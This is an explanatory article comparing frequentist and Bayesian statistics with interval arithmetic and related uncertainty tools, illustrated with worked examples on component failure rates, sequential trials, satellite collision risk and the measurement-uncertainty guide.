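# Does the frequentist-Bayesian divide matter in applied modelling, or are uncertainty tools interchangeable?

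## What do the two schools disagree about, and what other tools do modellers use?

Engineers, financial analysts and planners use mathematical models to estimate quantities they cannot observe directly, such as the failure rate of a component or the largest loss a portfolio might suffer next year. They also have to choose how to express the uncertainty in these estimates. Statistics has two main traditions for doing this. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantity and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it in light of data. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would be right or wrong over repeated use, whatever the true value is. Other tools work with bounds, worst cases or imagined futures, often without any probabilities.

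Statisticians argued over the two traditions for much of the twentieth century. Simon French, a decision analyst who has called himself a Bayesian since 1971, remembers the exchanges as "almost gladiatorial". French (2025) writes in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* that professional statisticians now accept Bayesian methods, partly because computers have made the calculations practical, but that some research fields and journals lag behind.

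### Twenty tests without a failure

Suppose an engineer tests 20 parts of a new type and none fails. A customer wants to know the failure rate, meaning the share of such parts that would fail the same test. The obvious estimate is zero, but it would also be zero after two tests or two hundred without a failure. So the engineer gives an upper limit on the rate instead.

A frequentist engineer considers each candidate failure rate p in turn. If parts fail independently, all 20 pass with probability (1 − p)^20. At p = 0.05 this is 36%, so 20 clean tests would be unsurprising. At p = 0.20 it is about 1%. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping* (Leemis, 2006) gives the same formula as a lower limit on reliability. By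 this formula, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.259 after 10 clean tests and 0.030 after 100.

The range from 0 to 0.139 is a 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the procedure's coverage, which is the share of repeated uses in which the interval contains the true value. An engineer who tested batches of 20 for a whole career and used this rule to calculate a limit for each batch, including those with failures, would state a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Coverage can be higher than 95% because, if the true rate is 0.10, for example, even the lowest possible limit, from a batch with no failures, is 0.139, so every limit is above the true rate and coverage is 100%. A frequentist assigns no probability to the claim that the particular part on the bench has a failure rate below 0.139, because the claim is either true or false.

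A Bayesian engineer also needs a prior, the probability distribution over the failure rate before the data come in. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of the observed data at that rate, here (1 − p)^20 again, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution after the data. *lifetime sample size* (2026) derives the posterior for pass/fail tests under a uniform prior. With m outcomes of one kind in N tests, it is a Beta(m + 1, N − m + 1) distribution, a member of a standard family on the range from 0 to 1. With no failures in 20 tests, that is Beta(1, 21). The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds p is then (1 − p)^21, which equals 5% at p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 0.133.

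The range from 0 to 0.133 is a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the unknown with a stated posterior probability. The engineer can tell the customer that, given the uniform prior and the 20 tests, there is a 95% probability that this part's failure rate is below 0.133, which is probably the kind of statement the customer wanted.

The two calculations differ only in an exponent, which is 20 in one and 21 in the other. Here the uniform prior has the same effect on the arithmetic as one extra clean test.

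| Failure rate p | Probability of 20 clean tests if the true rate is p | Posterior probability that the true rate exceeds p (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35.8% | 34.1% |
| 0.10 | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| 0.133 | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.139 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The middle column gives probabilities of data for an assumed failure rate, while the right-hand column gives probabilities of failure rates for the observed data. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes the two interpretations as orthogonal, with a frequentist moving along the data axis of a plane and a Bayesian along the parameter axis. They are easy to confuse here because the numbers are so close, and ordinary usage adds to the confusion. For instance, *lifetime sample size* uses the term "confidence level" for a quantity taken from a posterior distribution.

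The more direct Bayesian statement requires a prior. *Creating models in practice*, a guide for engineers, observes that modellers with no prior knowledge often assume a uniform distribution somewhat arbitrarily. A uniform prior is an odd choice for a manufactured part, because it implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that more than half of all the parts will fail. Leemis found it "overly pessimistic" for a component that had passed all 28 of its tests. A different prior would change the limit, sometimes by a lot when there are few data.

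Both limits also depend on the assumption that the tests are independent and have the same failure rate, which is not something the two schools disagree about. If all 20 parts came from one unusually good batch, 0.139 and 0.133 would be equally misleading.

The problem matters where a failure could kill people. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software of the kind that protects nuclear plants, where an assessor may have seen a long run of correct operation and no failures. The assessor states only beliefs backed by strong evidence, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range, rather than committing to one prior. The calculation then finds the worst posterior answer among all the priors that fit those beliefs.

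### Three disputes under one name

People who argue over "Bayesian versus frequentist" may disagree about what probability is, what makes an inference good, or which algorithm to run on a given project. A person can take the Bayesian side on one of these questions and the frequentist side on another.

The textbook chapter *A source of the divide* contrasts two views of probability, as relative frequency and as degree of belief. If probability is relative frequency, we can speak of the probability that a part of this type fails, because there are many parts, but not of the probability that the failure rate is below 0.133, because there is only one failure rate and it does not vary. If probability is degree of belief, both make sense. French points out that because frequentists reject probability distributions over a fixed parameter, they cannot use probability to answer directly the questions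 scientists tend to ask, such as which range the parameter probably lies in.

Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that after more than fifty years of using failure probabilities, structural engineers still disagree about what they mean. Some read a structure's failure probability as the average number of collapses to expect in a set of similar structures, others as a degree of belief, and still others as a nominal figure, conditional on a model and useful mainly for comparing decisions. *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*, an annex to the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, adopts the Bayesian reading. As a safeguard, where data are lacking, the spread in its distributions reflects the judgement of a group of engineers rather than the opinion of one.

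The statistician Andrew Gelman's post *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) discusses Don Rubin's old remark that Bayesian statistics is a framework for producing inferences and frequentist statistics is a framework for evaluating them. On that view, modellers don't have to choose between the two. An engineer can compute the credible limit of 0.133 and then ask how often limits computed that way would be too low.

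How often the Bayesian limits hold depends on what one averages over. If true failure rates were spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the limits would hold exactly 95% of the time. If the true rate is instead fixed at 0.135, twenty tests produce no failures about 5.5% of the time, and the engineer's stated limit of 0.133 is then too low. Coverage at that rate is 94.5%, slightly below the stated 95%. A commenter on the post uses this difference to distinguish the schools. By the commenter's definition, frequentists want properties that hold for every value of the parameter, while Bayesians care which prior, data model and loss function would make a procedure the right one. Gelman uses "frequentist" more broadly, for any evaluation that assumes a distribution for the data, and sees no reason for a Bayesian to care about the worst case over all parameter values.

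The two schools agree more on how to check methods than on what probability means. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a growing number of statisticians on both sides endorse testing methods over repeated samples. It also notes, in the frequentist's favour, that a procedure that is reliable at every parameter value is reliable on average under any prior, provided that the model of the data is right. The method that gives the limit of 0.139 is reliable at every parameter value and the one that gives 0.133 is not, which is why 0.139 is the more cautious limit.

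The remaining question is which algorithm to use. The mathematician Andrew Critch, in *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown*, objects to treating a person's stance on all these matters as a single yes or no. Critch thinks that beliefs should behave like probabilities, that whether the word "probability" should also cover proportions is a question of wording, and that the choice of method depends on the situation. Someone who trusts the model, but expects its parameters to change from one situation to the next, should want a method that does well across all the data sets the model could generate. Someone who doubts the model, or expects the same parameters to hold in many future situations, should want the method that does best given the data actually observed. In the parts example, an engineer who screens a different component every week would lean towards the confidence limit, and one who will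 use a single component for ten years would lean towards the posterior. One reader replied that Critch's "frequentist" method is still designed to give the best expected result, and that a true frequentist would guard against the worst-case parameter values.

### Variability and ignorance

The distinction between variability and ignorance applies whichever school or tool a modeller uses. Variability (aleatory uncertainty) consists of differences between cases that more knowledge would not remove. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is a lack of knowledge about a quantity, which more information could reduce. Because of variability, even an engineer who knew the parts' failure rate to be exactly 0.10 could not tell whether the next part would fail. Not knowing whether the rate is 0.10 or 0.01 is ignorance. Another 80 tests without a failure would lower the frequentist limit from 0.139 to 0.030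 but would not change the variation between parts.

Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, 2026) use the example of wind on a building. The wind varies however much engineers know about it (aleatory uncertainty), but their statistics come from a limited record and improve as it grows (epistemic uncertainty). Li and colleagues warn that engineers often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in one calculation, which can bias the result and lead people to misread it.

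The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, so the label depends partly on who is modelling. If the engineer discovered that nearly all failing parts came from one furnace, some of what had looked like variability would turn out to be ignorance. The risk analyst Scott Ferson, in an email reply to Kaizer's (2020) talk *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared separating the two in fine detail to dividing ice from snow.

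Nearly everyone broadly accepts the distinction between variability and ignorance, but they disagree about how to use it. Many Bayesians use probability distributions for both. Frequentists use them only for variability. Ferson and a number of other engineers also want to use probability for variability, but they think ignorance may need a method that does not require assigning a probability to every possibility, because spreading probability over a range of values implies more knowledge than the analyst has.

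### Tools outside the two schools

*Interval arithmetic* is calculation with lower and upper bounds. An engineer who knows only the limits of each input carries both limits through every step. If the input limits are right, the final bounds are guaranteed to contain the result. No value inside the bounds is treated as more likely than another.

*Scenario analysis* means working out what a model or plan does under a few specified futures, usually without giving them probabilities. The engineer might ask what happens to the warranty budget if one part in a hundred fails, or one in ten. A stress test is a severe scenario analysis, used to check whether a design or an institution survives a specified bad event.

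*Maximin* is a rule for choosing between options, while the other tools describe uncertainty. It picks the option whose worst outcome is best, so a buyer who followed it would compare suppliers only by each one's worst possible outcome. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* cautions that the rule's pessimism expresses the decision maker's attitude to risk and is not a theory about the world.

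A *probability box* is a pair of bounds between which a cumulative probability distribution must lie when it is not known exactly. A cumulative distribution gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity is at or below it. The distribution represents variability, and the gap between the bounds represents ignorance. As good information accumulates, the bounds move closer to a single curve.

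Much of the appeal of these tools is that they can be used when probabilities are hard to obtain. Although French is a Bayesian, he adopts the idea of deep uncertainty from the policy analyst Warren Walker and colleagues. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. His example is early 2020, when governments wanted Covid forecasts before anyone had much to base them on. Modellers can also combine these tools with statistical ones. The software assessor who searches many priors for the worst posterior answer uses Bayes' theorem and maximin in the same calculation.

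### Three answers

One view is that the divide is fundamental. French quotes the statistician Denis Lindley, who held in 1992 that people should use probabilities to describe every quantity they do not know, and should make decisions that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. If Lindley is right, modellers need a probability for the unknown quantity, which neither the limit of 0.139 nor interval arithmetic provides. A strict frequentist can consider the divide just as deep, because the limit of 0.133 relies on a prior that nobody measured to assign a probability to a fixed number.

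Another answer is that the tools are much the same. A customer who would buy the part at 0.139 would almost certainly buy it at 0.133. Ferson describes an emerging consensus among engineers that is "mostly disinterested in the controversies". These engineers care about which calculations are possible and what they mean for things people can measure. But they do care which tools they use, because they think it dangerous to treat ignorance as if it were variability.

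On the remaining view, the choice should depend on the task and on the expected challenge, meaning the question or test that someone other than the modeller will put to the model. Suppose the customer's auditor asks how often the engineer's limits prove too low. The engineer can answer with the method's coverage. If the customer asks how likely it is that this part fails more than one time in ten, the engineer needs a posterior, which gives a probability of 11% with the uniform prior. Li and colleagues recommend choosing among models of ignorance by the information available and the purpose of the analysis, and French now accepts "horses for courses", though he says he defines the courses rather carefully. In the discussion after Kaizer's talk, the risk researcher Ullrika Sahlin proposed leaving the choice to the assessors as long as they can give reasons for it. Ferson thought this "a bit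 anarchic", because there are wrong ways to do it and someone has to be able to say which they are.

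## When does the choice between a Bayesian and a frequentist method change the answer?

For the 20 clean tests, the frequentist and Bayesian methods gave nearly the same limit, 0.139 and 0.133. When used to estimate an average, they can give exactly the same numbers.

### Why the answers usually agree

Suppose an engineer breaks 25 steel cables and finds an average breaking load of 100 kilonewtons (kN). The engineer knows from past production that the breaking loads of individual cables have a standard deviation of 10 kN. The standard error of the average, roughly its typical distance from the true average, is then 10/√25 = 2 kN. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval is 100 ± 1.96 × 2, or 96.1 to 103.9 kN.

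A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over the true average gets a 95% credible interval of 96.1 to 103.9 kN. The normal formula depends only on the distance between the observed and true averages, so the curve showing how estimates scatter around the truth has the same shape as the curve showing where the truth may lie around the estimate. In a talk published by the BIPM (2014), the international bureau for measurement standards, the speaker noted that the intervals also coincide when the scatter is unknown, if the Bayesian uses a standard default called the Jeffreys prior. The speaker stressed that the numbers still mean different things.

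The two methods give different answers once the Bayesian has real prior information. Suppose tests on a similar cable suggest a true average of about 90 kN, with a standard deviation of 4 kN. Bayes' theorem weights each source by one over its variance, so the 25 new tests get 80% of the weight and the prior gets 20%. The posterior centres on 98 kN, with a credible interval from 94.5 to 101.5 kN. With 250 tests and the same average, the prior would get only about 2% of the weight and the posterior would centre on 99.8 kN.

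The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. The posterior's standard deviation approaches the frequentist standard error, the prior's influence vanishes, and the coverage of 95% credible intervals approaches 95%.

The theorem assumes that the model of the data is right, that it changes smoothly with the parameter, and that different parameter values produce distinguishable data. It also assumes that the number of parameters stays the same as the data grow, that the true value lies inside the permitted range rather than on its edge, and that the prior spreads some probability smoothly around the true value. An engineer whose prior gave no probability to averages above 95 kN would never learn that the true average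 was 100 kN, however many cables they tested.

These conditions often fail in applied work. If the 250 cables came from five coils of steel, and cables from the same coil resemble each other, the tests contain much less information than the calculation assumes and both intervals are too narrow. If the model is wrong, the two methods can also give different answers in very large samples. A commenter on Gelman's *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* gives the example of a randomised trial analysed by regression. Frequentists can calculate an interval for the average treatment effect that keeps its coverage even if the regression model is wrong, while the usual Bayesian regression interval does not.

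The theorem also applies only to estimating a parameter under a smooth prior. It does not cover tests of whether the parameter is exactly zero, or the probability of a region much smaller than the standard error.

### Studies that tried both

*Contrasting Bayesian and frequentist model building for descriptive research questions* (Nold, Hubin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly for STRATOS, an international group of statisticians that writes guidance on observational studies. Four statisticians, each leaning towards one school, write analysis plans, and each then checks a plan from the other side. The presentation covers the first of four planned case studies, which uses Austrian data from the 2018 PISA survey of 15-year-olds to describe which pupils feel they do not belong at school. The Bayesian analysis found that bullying mattered a good deal and truancy in the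 school rather little. The frequentist check found the same pattern, with almost identical gaps between the model's predictions and the data. The main practical difference was that the Bayesian calculation generated enough output to cause storage problems.

This is fairly weak evidence that the choice of school doesn't matter, because the frequentist was trying to copy the Bayesian analysis as closely as possible, with the same data, variables and type of model. The comparison therefore tests only the last step of the work, not whether two statisticians working separately would have built the same model.

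*All About That Bayes* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) draws its evidence from three software-engineering researchers who teach Bayesian methods and presumably want them to matter. One of them, Robert Feldt, said that even their own published papers had "rarely found a big difference" between Bayesian and frequentist analyses. The group expected differences with small samples and with nested data, such as repeated measurements of developers who work within projects within companies. Julian Frattini described reworking an earlier paper's analysis one step at a time. The largest changes usually came from revising the causal assumptions (which variables influence which), and some reported effects disappeared altogether. Feldt now thinks persuading colleagues to do causal analysis is much more important than converting them to Bayesian methods. But Frattini also pointed out that most of their Bayesian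 analyses have no frequentist counterpart, so the group's impression rests on a limited number of comparisons.

Forster, Novelli and Welch (2026), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Sequential Experiments for Pandemic-Disrupted Clinical Trials*, applied four frequentist and two Bayesian designs to data from DISC, a British trial of treatments for a condition that bends the fingers, whose recruitment the pandemic had seriously disrupted. All six designs led to the same conclusion as the original trial about which treatment was better. However, the frequentist and Bayesian designs led to different recommendations about restarting recruitment, and so reached that conclusion with different amounts of data.

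Designers of trials usually fix two probabilities in advance: the chance of a positive result if the treatment does nothing, and the chance if it works as well as hoped. Slides by the statistician Christopher Jennison suggest that the prior then has little effect on the conclusion. But it still affects which design has the lowest expected cost, because that depends on how likely the designer thinks each possible treatment effect is. This matters to a hospital deciding whether to recruit hundreds more patients.

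Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, expect the choice of method to matter less when the analyst fixes the design in advance, the sample is moderate, the assumptions hold up, and the signal is clearly strong or clearly absent. Much routine work meets these conditions, and the disagreements come from problems that fail at least one of them.

### Looking at the data before the end

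Suppose an engineer tests parts one at a time and the twentieth is the first to fail. If the plan was to test 20 parts, the frequentist 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.216, the rate at which 20 tests would produce at most one failure 5% of the time. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, the same results give a limit of 0.146, the rate at which the first 19 parts would all pass 5% of the time. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets a limit of 0.207 under either plan, because the plan changes the probability of the data only by a factor that does not depend on the failure rate, and that factor cancels in Bayes' theorem.

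Many Bayesians think it absurd that the engineer's private intentions should change what the tests show about the parts. Frequentists answer that coverage is a property of the whole procedure, including the rule for stopping.

The frequentist worry is most serious when people stop collecting data because the results look good. Patra and Jha simulated trials of a reading app that had no effect. After every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000 per group, the analyst calculated a p-value, which is the probability of a difference in scores at least as large as the one observed if the app does nothing. The analyst stopped and declared an effect as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. Across 20,000 simulated trials, 37.6% produced a false alarm, and 19.5% had done so by 100 pupils per group. A single test at the end gave a false alarm 5.1% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

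Patra and Jha also tried a rule that produced false alarms in only 2.2% of trials. At each look the analyst calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and stopped only if it reached 20 in favour of an effect. If the app does nothing, this Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the trial runs. Statisticians call a quantity with this property an e-value. The false alarm rate was below this 5% limit partly because the trial ended at 1,000 pupils per group and the analyst looked only after every tenth.

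The rule with the 2.2% false alarm rate uses a Bayesian quantity, but the reason to trust it is a frequentist guarantee. Other Bayesian rules do as badly as the repeated p-value. Suppose a Bayesian with a flat prior stops as soon as either the posterior probability that the app helps or the posterior probability that it harms exceeds 97.5%. With normally distributed scores, this rule stops at exactly the same moments as the p-value rule, so it has the same 37.6% false alarm rate. The review *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) likewise warns that Bayesian designs can inflate false alarms if they ignore the repeated looks, and proposes adjusting them to control their error rates.

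Bayesians have a good reply, though it depends on the prior. Suppose half of all reading apps do nothing and the effects of the other half follow the prior used in the Bayes factor. Then among trials that stop with a Bayes factor of 20 or more, at most 1 in 21 involves a useless app, no matter how often the analyst checked the data. The false alarm rate of 37.6% applies to apps with an effect of exactly zero, which Gelman regards as a "generally irrelevant condition" for most problems. This reply is less convincing to someone judging a product from a company that chose both the prior and when to stop.

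Protection against unlimited looking makes real effects harder to detect. When the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-value rule had detected this in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, compared with 52% for a single test planned for that sample size. If the analyst can decide on a few looks in advance, conventional designs lose much less power. In one such design, the p-value must fall below about 0.005 at the halfway point or below about 0.048 at the end, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

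### Lindley's paradox

The two schools can also reach opposite conclusions after a single look at the data, a problem Lindley described in 1957. If an estimate lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, its p-value is 0.05, and a frequentist who uses the conventional threshold rejects the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero, whatever the sample size.

A Bayesian who tests the same hypothesis has to say what the effect might be if it is not zero. One common default is the unit-information prior, a normal distribution around zero that contains as much information as a single observation. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is then

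√(1 + n) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)),

where z is the number of standard errors, here 1.96. With 100 observations it is 1.5, which is hardly evidence for anything. With 10,000 observations it is about 15. Someone who began with even odds would now think it 94% likely that the effect is exactly zero, after seeing data that the frequentist took as evidence against this.

This happens because 1.96 standard errors is a much smaller effect in the larger sample. Measured in standard deviations of a single observation, the estimate is 0.196 at n = 100 and 0.0196 at n = 10,000. The alternative hypothesis spreads its probability over effects as large as one or two, so it gives little probability to estimates close to 0.0196. Under the zero hypothesis, estimates usually fall within about 0.02 of zero. An estimate of 0.0196 is near the edge of that range but still much more probable than under the alternative.

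The answer therefore depends on the width of the prior under the alternative hypothesis, and more data do not remove this dependence. In the reading-app example, Patra and Jha hold the p-value at 0.034 and vary the prior. The Bayes factor begins to favour zero effect at about 173 pupils per group if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, at 693 if it is 0.5, and at 4,283 if it is 0.2. They have now corrected an earlier version of their paper, which said that all methods reach the same conclusion in a large trial with a fixed plan.

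The two methods agree if the question is how large the effect is. With 10,000 pupils per group and an estimated gain of 0.030, the confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.058. A Bayesian who uses a smooth prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, and puts no special weight on zero, gets the same interval to three decimal places. The school district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 was not worth paying for, so under either analysis it would not buy the app. Lindley's paradox matters only if there is a serious possibility that the effect is exactly zero. That may be true in a search for a new particle, but it is hard to believe of most changes to a product, a process or a classroom.

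### Collisions that look less likely when the data are worse

Satellite operators have to decide whether to move a spacecraft when another object is due to pass close by. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance d, with a position error of standard deviation s in each direction across the path. The objects collide if their centres pass within the combined radius R. Under a flat prior, the posterior for the true relative position is a normal distribution around the estimated position. When R is small compared with s, the collision probability is roughly the area of a disc of radius R multiplied by the height of this distribution at distance d:

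(R²/2s²) × exp(−d²/2s²).

If R = 10 m and d = 200 m, the collision probability is 9.2 in 10,000 with a position error s of 141 m, but only 0.5 in 10,000 with an error of 1,000 m. The only difference is worse tracking. Operators commonly use 1 in 10,000 as the threshold for a manoeuvre, so in this case bad tracking would lead them not to manoeuvre. For any s above 707 m, the probability stays below the threshold even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

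*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson, 2019) argues that this reveals a general flaw in using probability distributions to express what data show about a fixed quantity. The theorem applies to any method that turns data into a bounded probability density over an unknown parameter. For any true value, any degree of belief short of certainty, and any frequency short of 100%, there is some false proposition about the parameter to which the method gives at least that much belief at least that often.

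This happens because almost any density gives a very high probability to the false proposition that the parameter is not within some tiny distance of its true value, if that distance is small enough. In the satellite case, "there will be no collision" is a proposition of this kind. If the two objects are in fact going to hit each other and s is 1,000 m, the posterior probability of a safe pass will be at least 99.995%, whatever the tracking data are.

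Balch and colleagues recommend that operators manoeuvre whenever the uncertainty region around the estimated position is compatible with a collision. An operator who follows this rule with a 95% region will fail to move before at most 5% of real collisions.

Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder (2020) replied in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* that one can avoid the problem and still use a distribution. They build a confidence distribution, a frequentist relative of the posterior obtained from confidence intervals at every level, directly for the miss distance. If the estimated distance is 200 m, the confidence that the true distance is at most 10 m equals the probability of an estimate of 200 m or more if the true distance were 10 m. This probability rises as the tracking gets worse.

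| Position error s | Bayesian collision probability (flat prior) | Confidence that the true miss distance is at most 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.07 in 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 100 m | 6.8 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 141 m | 9.2 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 500 m | 1.8 in 10,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 m | 0.5 in 10,000 | 98% |

The 98% in the last row means that the data give almost no reason to rule out a collision, not that a collision is 98% likely. This doesn't refute the theorem, since a confidence distribution can still give high confidence to other false propositions. For example, if the true distance is 500 m, it can give high confidence to the claim that the distance is not within a centimetre of 500 m, though nobody needs to act on that claim.

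Much of the trouble comes from the prior. A prior that is flat over positions favours larger distances, because there is more area further out. It gives 201 times as much weight to a miss between 1,000 and 1,010 m as to a miss of less than 10 m. A Bayesian may well say that this is correct. If objects pass at positions spread evenly over a wide area, only about 0.5 in 10,000 passes with these poor data will end in a collision, and the posterior is right on average. Under the alternative, the operator would have to move for nearly every pass with an estimated distance below about 2.4 km, the radius of the 95% region at s = 1,000 m.

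If the prior matches the traffic, the posterior is the better guide to how many collisions to expect over many passes. The uncertainty region limits how often an operator fails to move before a real collision. The operator should not treat a collision probability of 0.5 in 10,000 from poor tracking the same as one from good tracking. With poor tracking, the obvious response is to track the object again.

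### The dispute over the measurement guide

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) sets out how laboratories and industry around the world should calculate the uncertainty they state on a certificate. It uses frequentist methods for repeated readings and Bayesian degrees of belief for other information, such as a manufacturer's specification. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the guide, planned to revise it along Bayesian lines. In a survey report, the JCGM (2012) gave "conflicting (frequentist and Bayesian) views of probability" as the first reason for revising.

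Critics objected to the changes before a draft appeared. *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* warned that they were "most definitely not trivial". The speaker in the BIPM talk, a metrologist at New Zealand's Measurement Standards Laboratory, had a more specific complaint about Supplement 1, a 2008 companion to the guide. Supplement 1 already used Bayesian ideas. Its method draws random samples from the inputs' probability distributions and runs them through the measurement model (the Monte Carlo method).

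The speaker's example was the sum of two quantities, each measured ten times with equal scatter. To get a 95% interval, the older method multiplies the standard uncertainty by about 2.10, while Supplement 1 multiplies it by about 2.25. The wider interval contains the true sum about 96% of the time. The difference between the methods vanishes with many readings. The speaker suggested that the 7% difference in width matters because trading regulations and commercial contracts often rely on tests of samples, so stated uncertainties need to match real frequencies.

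Larger failures are possible when the measurement model is non-linear. The talk cites an example by the metrologist Blair Hall in which the Supplement 1 intervals never contain the true value. This can also happen in the satellite problem when the true miss distance is zero, because a 95% credible interval that leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end always starts above zero.

Bayesians and frequentists also disagree about what a published measurement is for. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, argues that physicists should publish a description of what they observed and let readers form their own beliefs, since readers may have different priors. If physicists expect three background events and record none, Porter would report an estimated signal of −3 events, even if the true signal cannot be negative. A Bayesian would find this an odd claim about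 the signal, but Porter answers that it describes the measurement.

The JCGM sent the draft revision to its member organisations and all national measurement institutes in December 2014, according to *Towards a new GUM* (Bich, Cox and Michotte, 2016). Metrologists strongly opposed it, and it never replaced the existing text. In 2026 the JCGM still maintains the 2008 edition, which is the 1995 guide with minor corrections, and publishes additional documents alongside it. The minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026) list a new part with worked examples, due by July 2026, and describe the draft of another part, on the Monte Carlo method, as well advanced. The 2008 guide had 6,874 views on the BIPM website in 2025, compared with 1,471 for Supplement 1.

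The committee has also failed to agree on what "measurement uncertainty" means. One of its working groups wanted to define it as the doubt that remains about a value after measurement, rather than as a mathematical quantity. About 450 people voted on the proposal at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds supported it, but half also wanted more justification. The committee's draft of its new vocabulary keeps the old definition.

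The Bayesian rewrite failed, but one of the ideas behind it is entering the old guide through a technical correction. At its *27th Meeting* in January 2025, the JCGM discussed an inconsistency in how the guide handles non-linear models. According to the minutes, Supplement 1 is the "gold standard" and the guide's corrected estimate matches it. The final circulation of the amendment began in December 2025.

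Bayesian and frequentist methods can make small corrections to the same estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory measures the side of a square plate as 10 cm, with an exaggerated standard uncertainty of 1 cm. The simple estimate of the area is 100 cm². Supplement 1 averages the squares of the values the side might have and gets 101 cm². A frequentist would subtract 1 cm² to get 99 cm², because the square of a noisy reading is on average 1 cm² larger than the true area.

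## What does interval arithmetic guarantee, and what does it cost?

If the laboratory knows only that the side of its square plate is between 9 and 11 cm, interval arithmetic puts the area between 81 and 121 cm². The laboratory doesn't have to defend a prior, imagine a long run of repeated measurements, or decide whether to add or subtract 1 cm². But the range is wide, and it gives no reason to expect 100 cm² rather than 82 cm².

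### The rules and the guarantee

Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty*, a report for the US engineering laboratory Sandia, give the rules for two intervals [a, b] and [c, d]:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Multiplication: the result runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd.
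- Division: multiply [a, b] by [1/d, 1/c], provided that zero does not lie between c and d.

Subtraction pairs each limit with the opposite limit of the other interval, because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible. So [5, 6] − [1, 3] is [2, 5]. Multiplication needs all four products of the limits because some of the numbers may be negative, so [−2, 3] × [4, 5] is [−10, 15].

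Computers store a limited number of digits, so interval software rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. To three decimal places, [2/3, 10/3] becomes [0.666, 3.334]. Ordinary rounding would give [0.667, 3.333] and cut off possible values at both ends. In a long calculation such losses can add up. Ferson and Siegrist's *Verified computation with probabilities* mentions a Patriot missile that, supposedly because of accumulated rounding error, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 people. With outward rounding, the interval widens as error accumulates, which warns the user.

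Interval arithmetic guarantees with mathematical certainty, not just at a 95% level, that correct input limits give correct final limits. Ferson and colleagues say this requires "full confidence" in the inputs, meaning that whoever states an interval is sure the value is inside it. Confidence and credible intervals don't meet this requirement. If an engineer feeds ten independent 95% intervals into a calculation, all ten contain their true values only about 60% of the time. Ferson (2007) writes in *Rough but ready tools for calculations under variability and uncertainty*, "You can still be wrong, but the method won't be the reason". Even an interval someone is sure of can be wrong, because instruments drift and people copy numbers incorrectly.

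The report's other condition is "no concentration", which means that the interval says nothing about probabilities inside it, not even that they are equal.

### When a variable appears twice

If x is somewhere between 0 and 1, x − x is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule includes impossible cases, such as the first x being 0 and the second being 1. The guarantee still holds, because zero is inside [−1, 1], but the interval is too wide to be useful.

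Ordinary engineering formulas have the same problem. Two resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂). If each is between 90 and 110 ohms, interval arithmetic gives [8,100, 12,100] ÷ [180, 220], or about 36.8 to 67.3 ohms. The equivalent formula 1/(1/R₁ + 1/R₂) uses each resistance only once and gives 45 to 55 ohms, which is the exact range. A formula in which each uncertain quantity appears once always gives the tightest bounds, so the first remedy is to rearrange the formula.

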